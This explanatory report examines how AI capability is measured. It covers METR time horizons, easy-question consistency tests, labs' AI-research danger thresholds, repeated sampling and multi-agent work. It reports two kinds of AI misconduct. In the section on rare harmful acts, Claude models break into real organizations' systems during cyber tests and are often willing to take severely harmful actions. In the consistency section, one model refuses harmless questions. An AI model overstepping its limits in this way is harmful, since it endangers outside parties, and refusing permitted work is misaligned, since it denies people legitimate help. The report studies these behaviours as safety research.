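The whole scale depends on human times, but METR has measured few of them for the longest tasks, which now matter most for rating the best models. METR (2026) reported in January that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 had measured times, while the other 26 had estimates. This is understandable, since having four engineers each attempt a forty-hour task takes a month of skilled work, and they may still fail.

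ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these errors could matter. METR treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis instead carried the uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the estimated times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

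The doubling time is more stable because the chart uses a logarithmic scale. If METR's engineers were all twice as fast as typical engineers, typical engineers would need twice the recorded time for every task, and every horizon based on their times would double. But the ratio between old and new models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time.

METR's estimates of task length leave out failed attempts, which can make a task look shorter than it would be for most people. If four people try a task and the two slowest give up, for example, METR averages only the times of the two who succeeded. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so METR's published horizons may be too low in this respect.

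An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time too. METR may have had stronger engineers working on its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test and asked METR for the data. If the engineers on one-hour tasks were typical but those on forty-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical, the forty-hour tasks would take a typical engineer 80 hours. Going from one hour to 80 takes 6.3 doublings, compared with 5.3 for going from one to forty. The number of months would be the same, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 3.0, and AI progress would be faster than it looked.

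### Does a human scale measure the same thing in a machine?

Even perfectly accurate human times might not measure difficulty for a model. Researchers who design exams and psychological tests have faced a similar problem for decades, because a test that works for one group may not work for another. In their terms, a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or programming skill.

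Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that researchers should not interpret a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait until they have checked that the test works the same way on models. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not indicate death.

The property they want researchers to check is *measurement invariance*. Let *X* be the answers to a test, *ξ* the trait that the test is meant to measure, and *g* the group that the test taker belongs to. *F* is the distribution of answers, meaning how likely each set of answers is. The test is invariant if, for every level *y* of the trait and every group:

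*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

This condition means that once someone knows how much of the trait a test taker has, knowing the test taker's group doesn't help predict their answers. A mathematics exam full of long English word problems fails this condition for students who are still learning English. If two students are equally good at mathematics, the one who reads English more slowly will get a lower mark, so the examiner can't treat the difference in marks as a difference in mathematical ability.

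Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire item that asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness explained about 36 percent of the variation in the answers. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-4 100 times, open-mindedness explained about 6 percent. The item may mean something different to the model, or open-mindedness may not be a useful way to describe the model at all. In either case, the item does not measure the same thing in GPT-4 as it does in people.

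The example shows how an ordinary-looking score can lose its meaning when a test for people is given to a model. But it covers only one item and an old model, and treating 100 runs of GPT-4 as 100 people is questionable, as Sühr and colleagues admit. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those items out.

Time horizons avoid some of this criticism because METR claims only that a model can complete certain tasks, not that it has a human trait. But the unit is human time. A tenfold increase in the horizon means the same improvement anywhere on the chart, as readers naturally assume, only if difficulty for AI increases with human time at a steady rate.

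### Ten times as long, but how much harder?

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption with METR's results for 26 models on all 228 tasks. METR's formula requires the log-odds of success to fall by the same amount each time the human time doubles. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible function *f*, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

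All the models share the same *f*, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were right, the fitted *f* would be a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than 2-minute ones.

A flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with human time, can make equal improvements in a model look very different on METR's chart. Suppose that each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but each doubling between 2 and 30 minutes adds only a tenth of a unit. That range contains 3.9 doublings, so an improvement of only 0.39 units would take a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Another improvement of the same size would take it from 30 minutes to about 40. The first would look like an enormous advance on the chart, while the second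 would be barely visible.

Nguyen and Fithian give the example that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters most for the chart's history, because models from around the time of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, passed through the flat stretch, so some of their apparent progress came from the scale. The new method substantially changed the horizons of six such models and moved some of them outside METR's original margins of error.

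Their method also predicted results better on tasks not used in the fitting. The researchers divided the tasks into five parts, fitted the curves on four and checked them on the fifth. The flexible curves had a better average score than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. But most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the old and new curves were almost the same for the strongest models.

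Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their method gives each model an ability score as well as a horizon. The human times help to estimate this score, but it is not measured in units of time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much models have improved at this set of tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

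The same check would be more important for longer tasks. The tasks analyzed took people up to about 30 hours, and the conversion need not follow a straight line beyond that. A forty-hour task might be hard because it needs a plan that stays coherent for a week, or it might consist of 80 half-hour tasks that a model can do one after another. Both take a person the same time, but the second kind might be much easier for a model.

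Outside software, human time may be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks. Another group found the same for a wide range of tasks from the labor market. A time horizon for bookkeeping would therefore need its own evidence. Nguyen and Fithian also assumed favorable answers to several harder questions, including whether METR's tasks are representative of real work.

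### Tasks that take people a minute

Human time does not measure difficulty for AI on every task, since a model that can do a week of programming may still have trouble with something that takes a person one minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on very easy questions. One is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what color the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

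The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants that need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers ran every question six times. They calculated the chance that a model would be right every time if it answered all four questions in a family four times each.

For a single question, this is the probability that four of the six runs, chosen at random, are all correct. If all six runs were correct, the probability is 1. If five were, it is one-third, because 5 of the 15 possible choices avoid the wrong answer. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions in a family gives the consistency score. A model that makes one mistake in 24 runs therefore has an ordinary average of about 96 percent but a consistency score of 33 percent.

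| Test taker | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People (original questions only) | 90.8% | Not measured |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, and averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. A small part of that second gap came from Opus 5.5 refusing to answer some harmless questions, which counted as failures.

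Some drop is inevitable with such a strict measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread at random, its score would have fallen from 97.8 percent to 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 percent. It fell only to 92.4 percent because the mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that the model usually got wrong. Results on METR's tasks were similar, with most models either passing or failing every run of a given task.

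Those questions are hard to identify by looking at them. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions look about as easy to a person, and they produced 11 wrong answers in total. Estimates of human working time would not have distinguished the hard question from the others.

Four people answered each original question without a calculator or any other tool, typically in about a minute. They were right 90.8 percent of the time, which is below the best models, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody asked people the variants or made them answer repeatedly, so there is no human score for consistency. Someone who made random slips 9.2 percent of the time would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time.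 Real people might do much better once they had understood the question, or worse as they got bored. The exam is therefore good evidence that models are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than people.

Its comparison of which questions people and models find hard is more useful here. On the original questions, before any were removed for being too hard, people did worst on mathematics and following exact rules (76 percent) and best on questions about images (84 percent). On the final set, the models averaged 98 percent in mathematics and 83 percent on images. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the categories that people found easier tended to be harder for models. Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon had less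 time to reason, its consistency score fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 on images.

Some of this reversal may come from how the researchers chose the questions, since at least one model had to get each question wrong. Models are very good at logic, so the writers probably had to make the logic puzzles trickier than the counting puzzles, which would make them harder for people too. The correlation might be weaker in a random sample of easy questions. But the reversal is still a problem for measurement invariance. A person and a model with the same total score would have quite different chances of getting a counting question right, so the total cannot mean the same thing for both.

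GPT-6 Astra shows how poorly a time horizon carries over to other kinds of task. Its horizon on METR's tasks is about a work week, or 2,400 minutes. With the slope from the worked example, *β* = 0.6, a model with this horizon would succeed on 99.9 percent of one-minute tasks and get 16 in a row right about 98 percent of the time. On *Humanity's First Exam* it scored 83 percent. The results are compatible because METR tested software work, while Kelly and colleagues collected questions that had already caused trouble for models. But someone who knew only the horizon would have no reason to expect a problem with the coffee mugs.

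### Measuring output instead of ability

An employer might reply that none of this matters to her, because a correct month-end report is worth the same whether a person or a model wrote it. On this view, a test of useful output doesn't have to measure any human trait.

The theory of measurement supports her up to a point. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of measure. In a *reflective* measure, a hidden trait causes the answers, as when anxiety leads someone to agree with several statements about worrying. In a *formative* measure, the researcher defines the score as a weighted sum of the things observed:

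score = Σ(weight × result)

A household's total spending, for example, is the sum of what its members pay for things like bread and rent, not a hidden quantity that causes those payments. A test can likewise add up the reports an agent finishes, and evaluators then don't need to ask whether the agent has the same trait as an accountant.

But someone still has to choose the weights. Sühr and colleagues point to MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, though nobody chose that weighting. If a score is meant to represent useful output, the weights should reflect how useful each result is, but most job-based tests weight every task equally.

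The reply also covers only the work that the agent has already done. If the employer uses the score to predict next month's report, or a different kind of report, she assumes that whatever produced the good results will produce more of them. This is usually reasonable with a human accountant, because people with the skills for one report tend to have the skills for another. The results on easy questions show that a model can have a very different combination of skills. She can safely use the score for tasks that closely resemble those in the test, but should be more careful the more a task differs from them.

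Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared predictions from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about real work done with AI inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks benchmarks are tidier than most real work because they favor tasks with a clear right answer.

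The exact ratios are doubtful. Naam did not have METR horizons for the models, so he estimated them from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. He also used the 80 percent horizon, the less reliable of METR's two figures. Moss argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are off by a factor of about ten. Some of the tasks inside the companies may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, even if his ratios were ten times too high, the predicted horizons would be three or four times as long as those in the companies' own data, which is enough to upset a plan to replace a team.

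Scores are more dependable for ranking models than for predicting what they will do. Sühr and colleagues accept that when researchers rebuilt well-known image tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same. They add that this holds only for models trained on the same data, so it doesn't apply to comparisons between models and people. The top-ranked model may also still not be good enough for the job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet both were among the six models that Hong found below Epoch AI's standard for employees.

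## Human roles as danger thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Epoch AI compared models with its own staff to find out how useful the models were, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare models with their researchers to decide when a model has become dangerous. If AI could do the research that improves AI (AI R&D), dangerous abilities might arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Each company has published a safety policy with thresholds for this risk and the precautions it plans to take when a model crosses one.

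### What the companies count as dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* base their thresholds on whose work a model could do and how fast AI is progressing.

| Policy | Whose work | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
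| Anthropic, July 2026 | All its research scientists and research engineers | Twice the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | No figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
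| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Any team of Google researchers who work on improving AI, at similar cost | Progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

In 2024 Anthropic had a single threshold, which a model could cross by either fully automating the junior researcher's work or causing the acceleration. Anthropic's (2026) version history shows how the company stopped using the junior researcher as a threshold. In March 2025 it made the two conditions separate thresholds. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the junior researcher's job, but wrote that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

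Under the July 2026 version, models instead cross the threshold if they could replace the entire research staff at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A model can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic now defines as doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The baseline is the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It also has to be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

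OpenAI measures its assistant against what its researchers could do in 2024. The fixed date matters because researchers in 2026 already work with agents. If a model had to add an assistant's worth of help on top of current tools, the bar would rise every year. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, prompted by a model that came close to the Critical level for hacking, not for research.

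Anthropic's commitments are looser. If a model crosses the research threshold and the company publishes its risk report with significant redactions, outside reviewers must see a nearly complete version. If Anthropic also has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk. But most of the strictest precautions are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

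OpenAI also uses a job title, "automated research intern", for a research goal rather than a safety threshold. According to Fortune, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and said in September 2026 that it had built one. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can choose its own questions.

### Replacing a researcher and speeding up a laboratory

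A model could do a junior researcher's job while the laboratory around it barely sped up, because research also takes computing time, decisions and people who check the results. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the general problem in 1967 when he pointed out that extra processors help only with the part of a program that they can share. If agents do a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives:

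speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

With half the work done ten times faster, the total is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times faster.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | How much faster they do it | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | It takes no time at all | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 |
| 50% | It takes no time at all | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 |

If junior researchers do a tenth of a laboratory's work, a model that replaced all of them would speed the laboratory up by only 11 percent, but it would still have crossed Anthropic's 2024 threshold. In the last row, the laboratory moves more than five times as fast, yet the agents may be unable to replace anyone, because everyone still does the remaining tenth of their job. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before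 AI fully automated it.

The fraction *f* is the share of time the work took before agents were introduced. It is easy to get wrong because once agents do half the work ten times faster, that half takes up only 9 percent of the new total (0.05 ÷ 0.55). Someone who looked at timesheets afterward might conclude that the agents had helped with something minor.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but people take on new tasks when AI makes them faster to do. METR (2026) distinguished "speed" from "value" in a survey of AI users for this reason. People who can suddenly make a chart in a minute will make charts they wouldn't have bothered with before. They save a lot of time on each one, but the value to their team may be small.

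### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster research doesn't translate directly into faster progress either, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. In an example from a footnote to Anthropic's policy, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to make it 27 times as effective, which is three years' worth of algorithmic improvement in one year.

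Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would require of researchers. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and in her simple model the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten, with a lot of uncertainty, because a faster laboratory uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

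She defines ten times as much labor as everyone thinking, reading and typing ten times faster, which would be worth much more than ten times as many employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold speed-up as one where Anthropic would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and staff who somehow worked four hours in every hour. The essay, from spring 2026, called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time.

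Cotra's formula predicts more progress from faster researchers than Amdahl's law does. Suppose that researchers become ten times faster and experiments do not. If each made up half of the work, Amdahl's law predicts that algorithms would improve 1.8 times as fast, and that overall progress, counting the steady growth in computing power, would be only 1.4 times as fast. In Cotra's model, algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast (√10), and overall progress is 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic would therefore be well short of its threshold under Amdahl's law and just past it under Cotra's model. The results differ because Cotra's model, unlike Amdahl's law, assumes that researchers with ten times as long to think can get more out of the same experiments, for example by dropping the bad ones before they run.

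### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration directly and published the results on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment apart from free tokens.

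They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

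Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump in the spring of 2026 and that the pace did not otherwise change.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but Anthropic also uses computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that accounting for this increase brings AI's share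 below 50 percent.

This is partly a disagreement about how to divide credit between AI and hardware, since Anthropic might not have wanted the extra hardware if AI hadn't made its researchers faster. The disagreement matters for regulation, because on Tadepalli's account a limit on computing power for research would slow progress more. It might not matter much for Anthropic's own threshold, which only requires that automation is plausibly a "substantial" cause, and a share of 40 percent could meet that requirement.

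Nobody outside can settle the question, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report. METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is among the most important findings, and readers have to take it on trust. They have some reason to trust METR, but it also depends on companies for access. METR disclosed that its criticism of redactions could reduce that access, and that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

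### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic judged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

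METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

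The difference between 1.97 and 2 affects which precautions Anthropic must take under its policy, but has no bearing on how dangerous a model is. Anthropic itself decides which precautions apply, based on numbers that could reasonably fall anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

### Code counts and randomized trials

Counts of code give much bigger numbers than METR's benchmark analysis does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that the increase still implied a researcher's total output had more than doubled. His estimate assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

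Randomized trials measure the gain more directly, and METR has run trials that compare developers' work with and without AI. But METR (2026) found that the trials systematically missed the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and they probably missed the heaviest AI users too. Its estimate was therefore likely too low, and METR expects the problem to get worse as developers come to expect more from AI.

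### Which threshold gives a better warning?

When a threshold is based on a human role, such as junior researcher, testers can collect that role's tasks and see whether a model does them before the model has had any effect on the company. But the result may not show how much the model would speed up research. A model might fail to replace a junior researcher because it forgets last month's conversations, while thousands of its copies speed up everyone else's experiments. Or it might pass but speed up research very little, because its experiments have to wait for computing power just as the replaced researcher's did.

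People also tend to judge by impression whether an AI can fill a role. METR gave little weight to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for grading itself. Outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. The essay suggests drawing the red line at the ability to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept, which takes a good researcher about two months. That line is more concrete and would be easier to check, but it sets the danger level in human working time, and an acceptable paper wouldn't necessarily make the next model any better.

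Acceleration is closer to what the companies fear, because rapid progress would leave safeguards behind, but it is detected late. OpenAI calls its threshold of a fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" and requires the speed-up to last several months. Three months at that pace would produce 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could declare the threshold crossed. Benchmarks add to the delay when models get close to full marks. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

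It seems sensible to use a role as the early warning and acceleration as the check on it, as OpenAI does at its Critical level, provided that a company acts when either threshold is met. A lower acceleration threshold would also help, because a company that prepares at 1.5 times the old rate doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1.7 or 2.

Even a perfect measure of research speed would not show whether people can still check the work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for companies and outsiders to track, including how researchers spend their time, how the company divides its computing power, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. They would be especially worried if AI made more of those decisions while people were finding more defects in its research. This could happen even if research had not sped up and AI had not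 replaced any junior researchers.

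## What many copies of one model can do

The tests behind job scores and danger thresholds usually give an agent one attempt at each task. A company using the agent can instead start 200 copies on the same problem and keep whichever answer works, or have the copies divide a large project among themselves. Either approach can make a model far more capable than you would expect from its single-attempt score, but only for some kinds of work.

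### Two hundred tries at a 2 percent chance

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, meaning that failing once doesn't make it more likely to fail again. The model fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 2 percent and *k* is 200, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. But one success takes 1 ÷ *p* tries on average, here 50, so at $10 a try, each solved task costs about $500.

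A benchmark score of 2 percent does not mean that the model has a 2 percent chance on every task, though. It could also have a 4 percent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The two cases look the same after one try and almost the same after ten:

| Tries per task | Solved if every task has a 2% chance | Solved if half have 4% and half are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
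| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

In the second case, no number of tries can take the model past 50 percent.

Real results are usually uneven too. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, attempt a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one try each. With 250 tries each, it solved 56 percent at least once, while the best single-attempt result then known was 43 percent. But if the model had had a 15.9 percent chance on every problem, ten tries would have solved about 82 percent. The problems it never solved must have been much harder for it, or impossible.

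*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the gains slow down. On any one problem, the chance of still having no solution shrinks exponentially with more tries. The average over many problems shrinks more slowly, because a few problems have tiny success rates. If each try has a 2 percent chance of success, 200 tries give a 98 percent chance of solving the problem. If each try has a 0.01 percent chance, reaching 98 percent takes about 40,000 tries. More tries don't help every model. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, an older family, 10,000 tries at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none.

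Testers also have to estimate *p* from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 runs right. Putting 20 percent into the formula gives a 49 percent chance of at least one correct answer in three tries, but this method underestimates the chance on average. Brown and colleagues instead calculated the chance that three runs picked at random from the ten include a correct one. Of the 120 possible choices, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or 53 percent.

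Extra tries add nothing when a model passes or fails every run of a task, as usually happened on METR's tasks.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

A correct answer is useful only if a person or program can recognize it. Brown and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, up to 10,000 tries at each of 128 mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. When they picked one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, the share answered correctly improved at most from 40.50 to 41.41 percent over the same range. The additional correct answers were too rare to win a vote against thousands of wrong ones.

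Software and formal mathematics avoid much of this problem. A program can run tests on code, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs.

For most office work the checker is a person, so each extra draft takes up someone's time. On GDPval's average task, one more draft from GPT-5 takes an expert about 113.5 minutes, nearly all of it for review, and saves her 404 minutes of work if it is good enough. Requesting a draft is worthwhile only if the chance that it will be good enough is above 28 percent (113.5 ÷ 404). GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent, which justifies a first draft. Its chance on a task it has already failed is probably lower, so the expert may then do better to do the task herself.

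### Rare harmful acts

The same formula applies to unwanted behavior. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, 50,000 runs will produce five cases on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent. A safety test with 1,000 runs would miss the behavior about 90 percent of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. Different requests carry different risks, so they write the chance of at least one harmful output from *n* requests as:

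1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in several thousand tries. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer for each request in a small test and took the ten highest. If *p* is the probability for the riskiest request, −log(−log *p*) tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Going from 1,000 requests to 10,000 therefore raises this quantity by about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so a line through the ten highest values can forecast the highest probability among many more requests.

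Researchers used sets of 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 requests. For requests about making dangerous substances, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough for a useful warning, but a tenfold error is large when a company has to decide whether a release is safe. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

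Accidents in Anthropic's testing show why that assumption matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The prompts had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. At that rate, about one in 23,500, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic later found a seventh run that its first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

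The rate varies widely between situations. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. When Anthropic built a new exercise with a similar misconfiguration, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30 percent of the time. If a thousand copies of Mythos 5 met such a situation on the same day, they would all share the same tendency, and a forecast based on the average rate of one in 23,500 would be too low by a factor of almost 20,000.

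### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Copies can also work together. In August 2026, Anthropic compared coordinated and independent agents on finding security flaws in open-source software. In the coordinated version, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview received the same prompt and a list of 15 software projects. Each had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the independent version, each agent searched an assigned part of the code alone.

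| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged the coordinated and independent agents comparable per token. Counting all flaws, the coordinated agents seem to have been three times as efficient, but Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to the core code. The coordinated agents could search anywhere, and about half of the 266 flaws they found were outside the core code. Coordination did not clearly make the agents better at searching the same code, but letting them choose where to look did help.

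The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so someone securing the software would have reason to use both. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this sort of specialization to outperform uncoordinated search in the future, but a single comparison is weak evidence for that.

Coordination may help more in real attacks than it did in this search. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an independent agent can find a flaw in one piece of code, whereas an attacker often has to combine several flaws. An agent that discovers one weakness can tell another agent what to look for next. Working in parallel also lets attackers do more before defenders respond.

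### When a team does worse than one agent

An agent that misses a flaw during a search doesn't spoil the other agents' work, but a mistake is more likely to do so when agents build a game together. In 12-hour experiments, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build games, and tried five Claude models. The games were bad in every case, with confusing interfaces and speeds that made them unplayable for people. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

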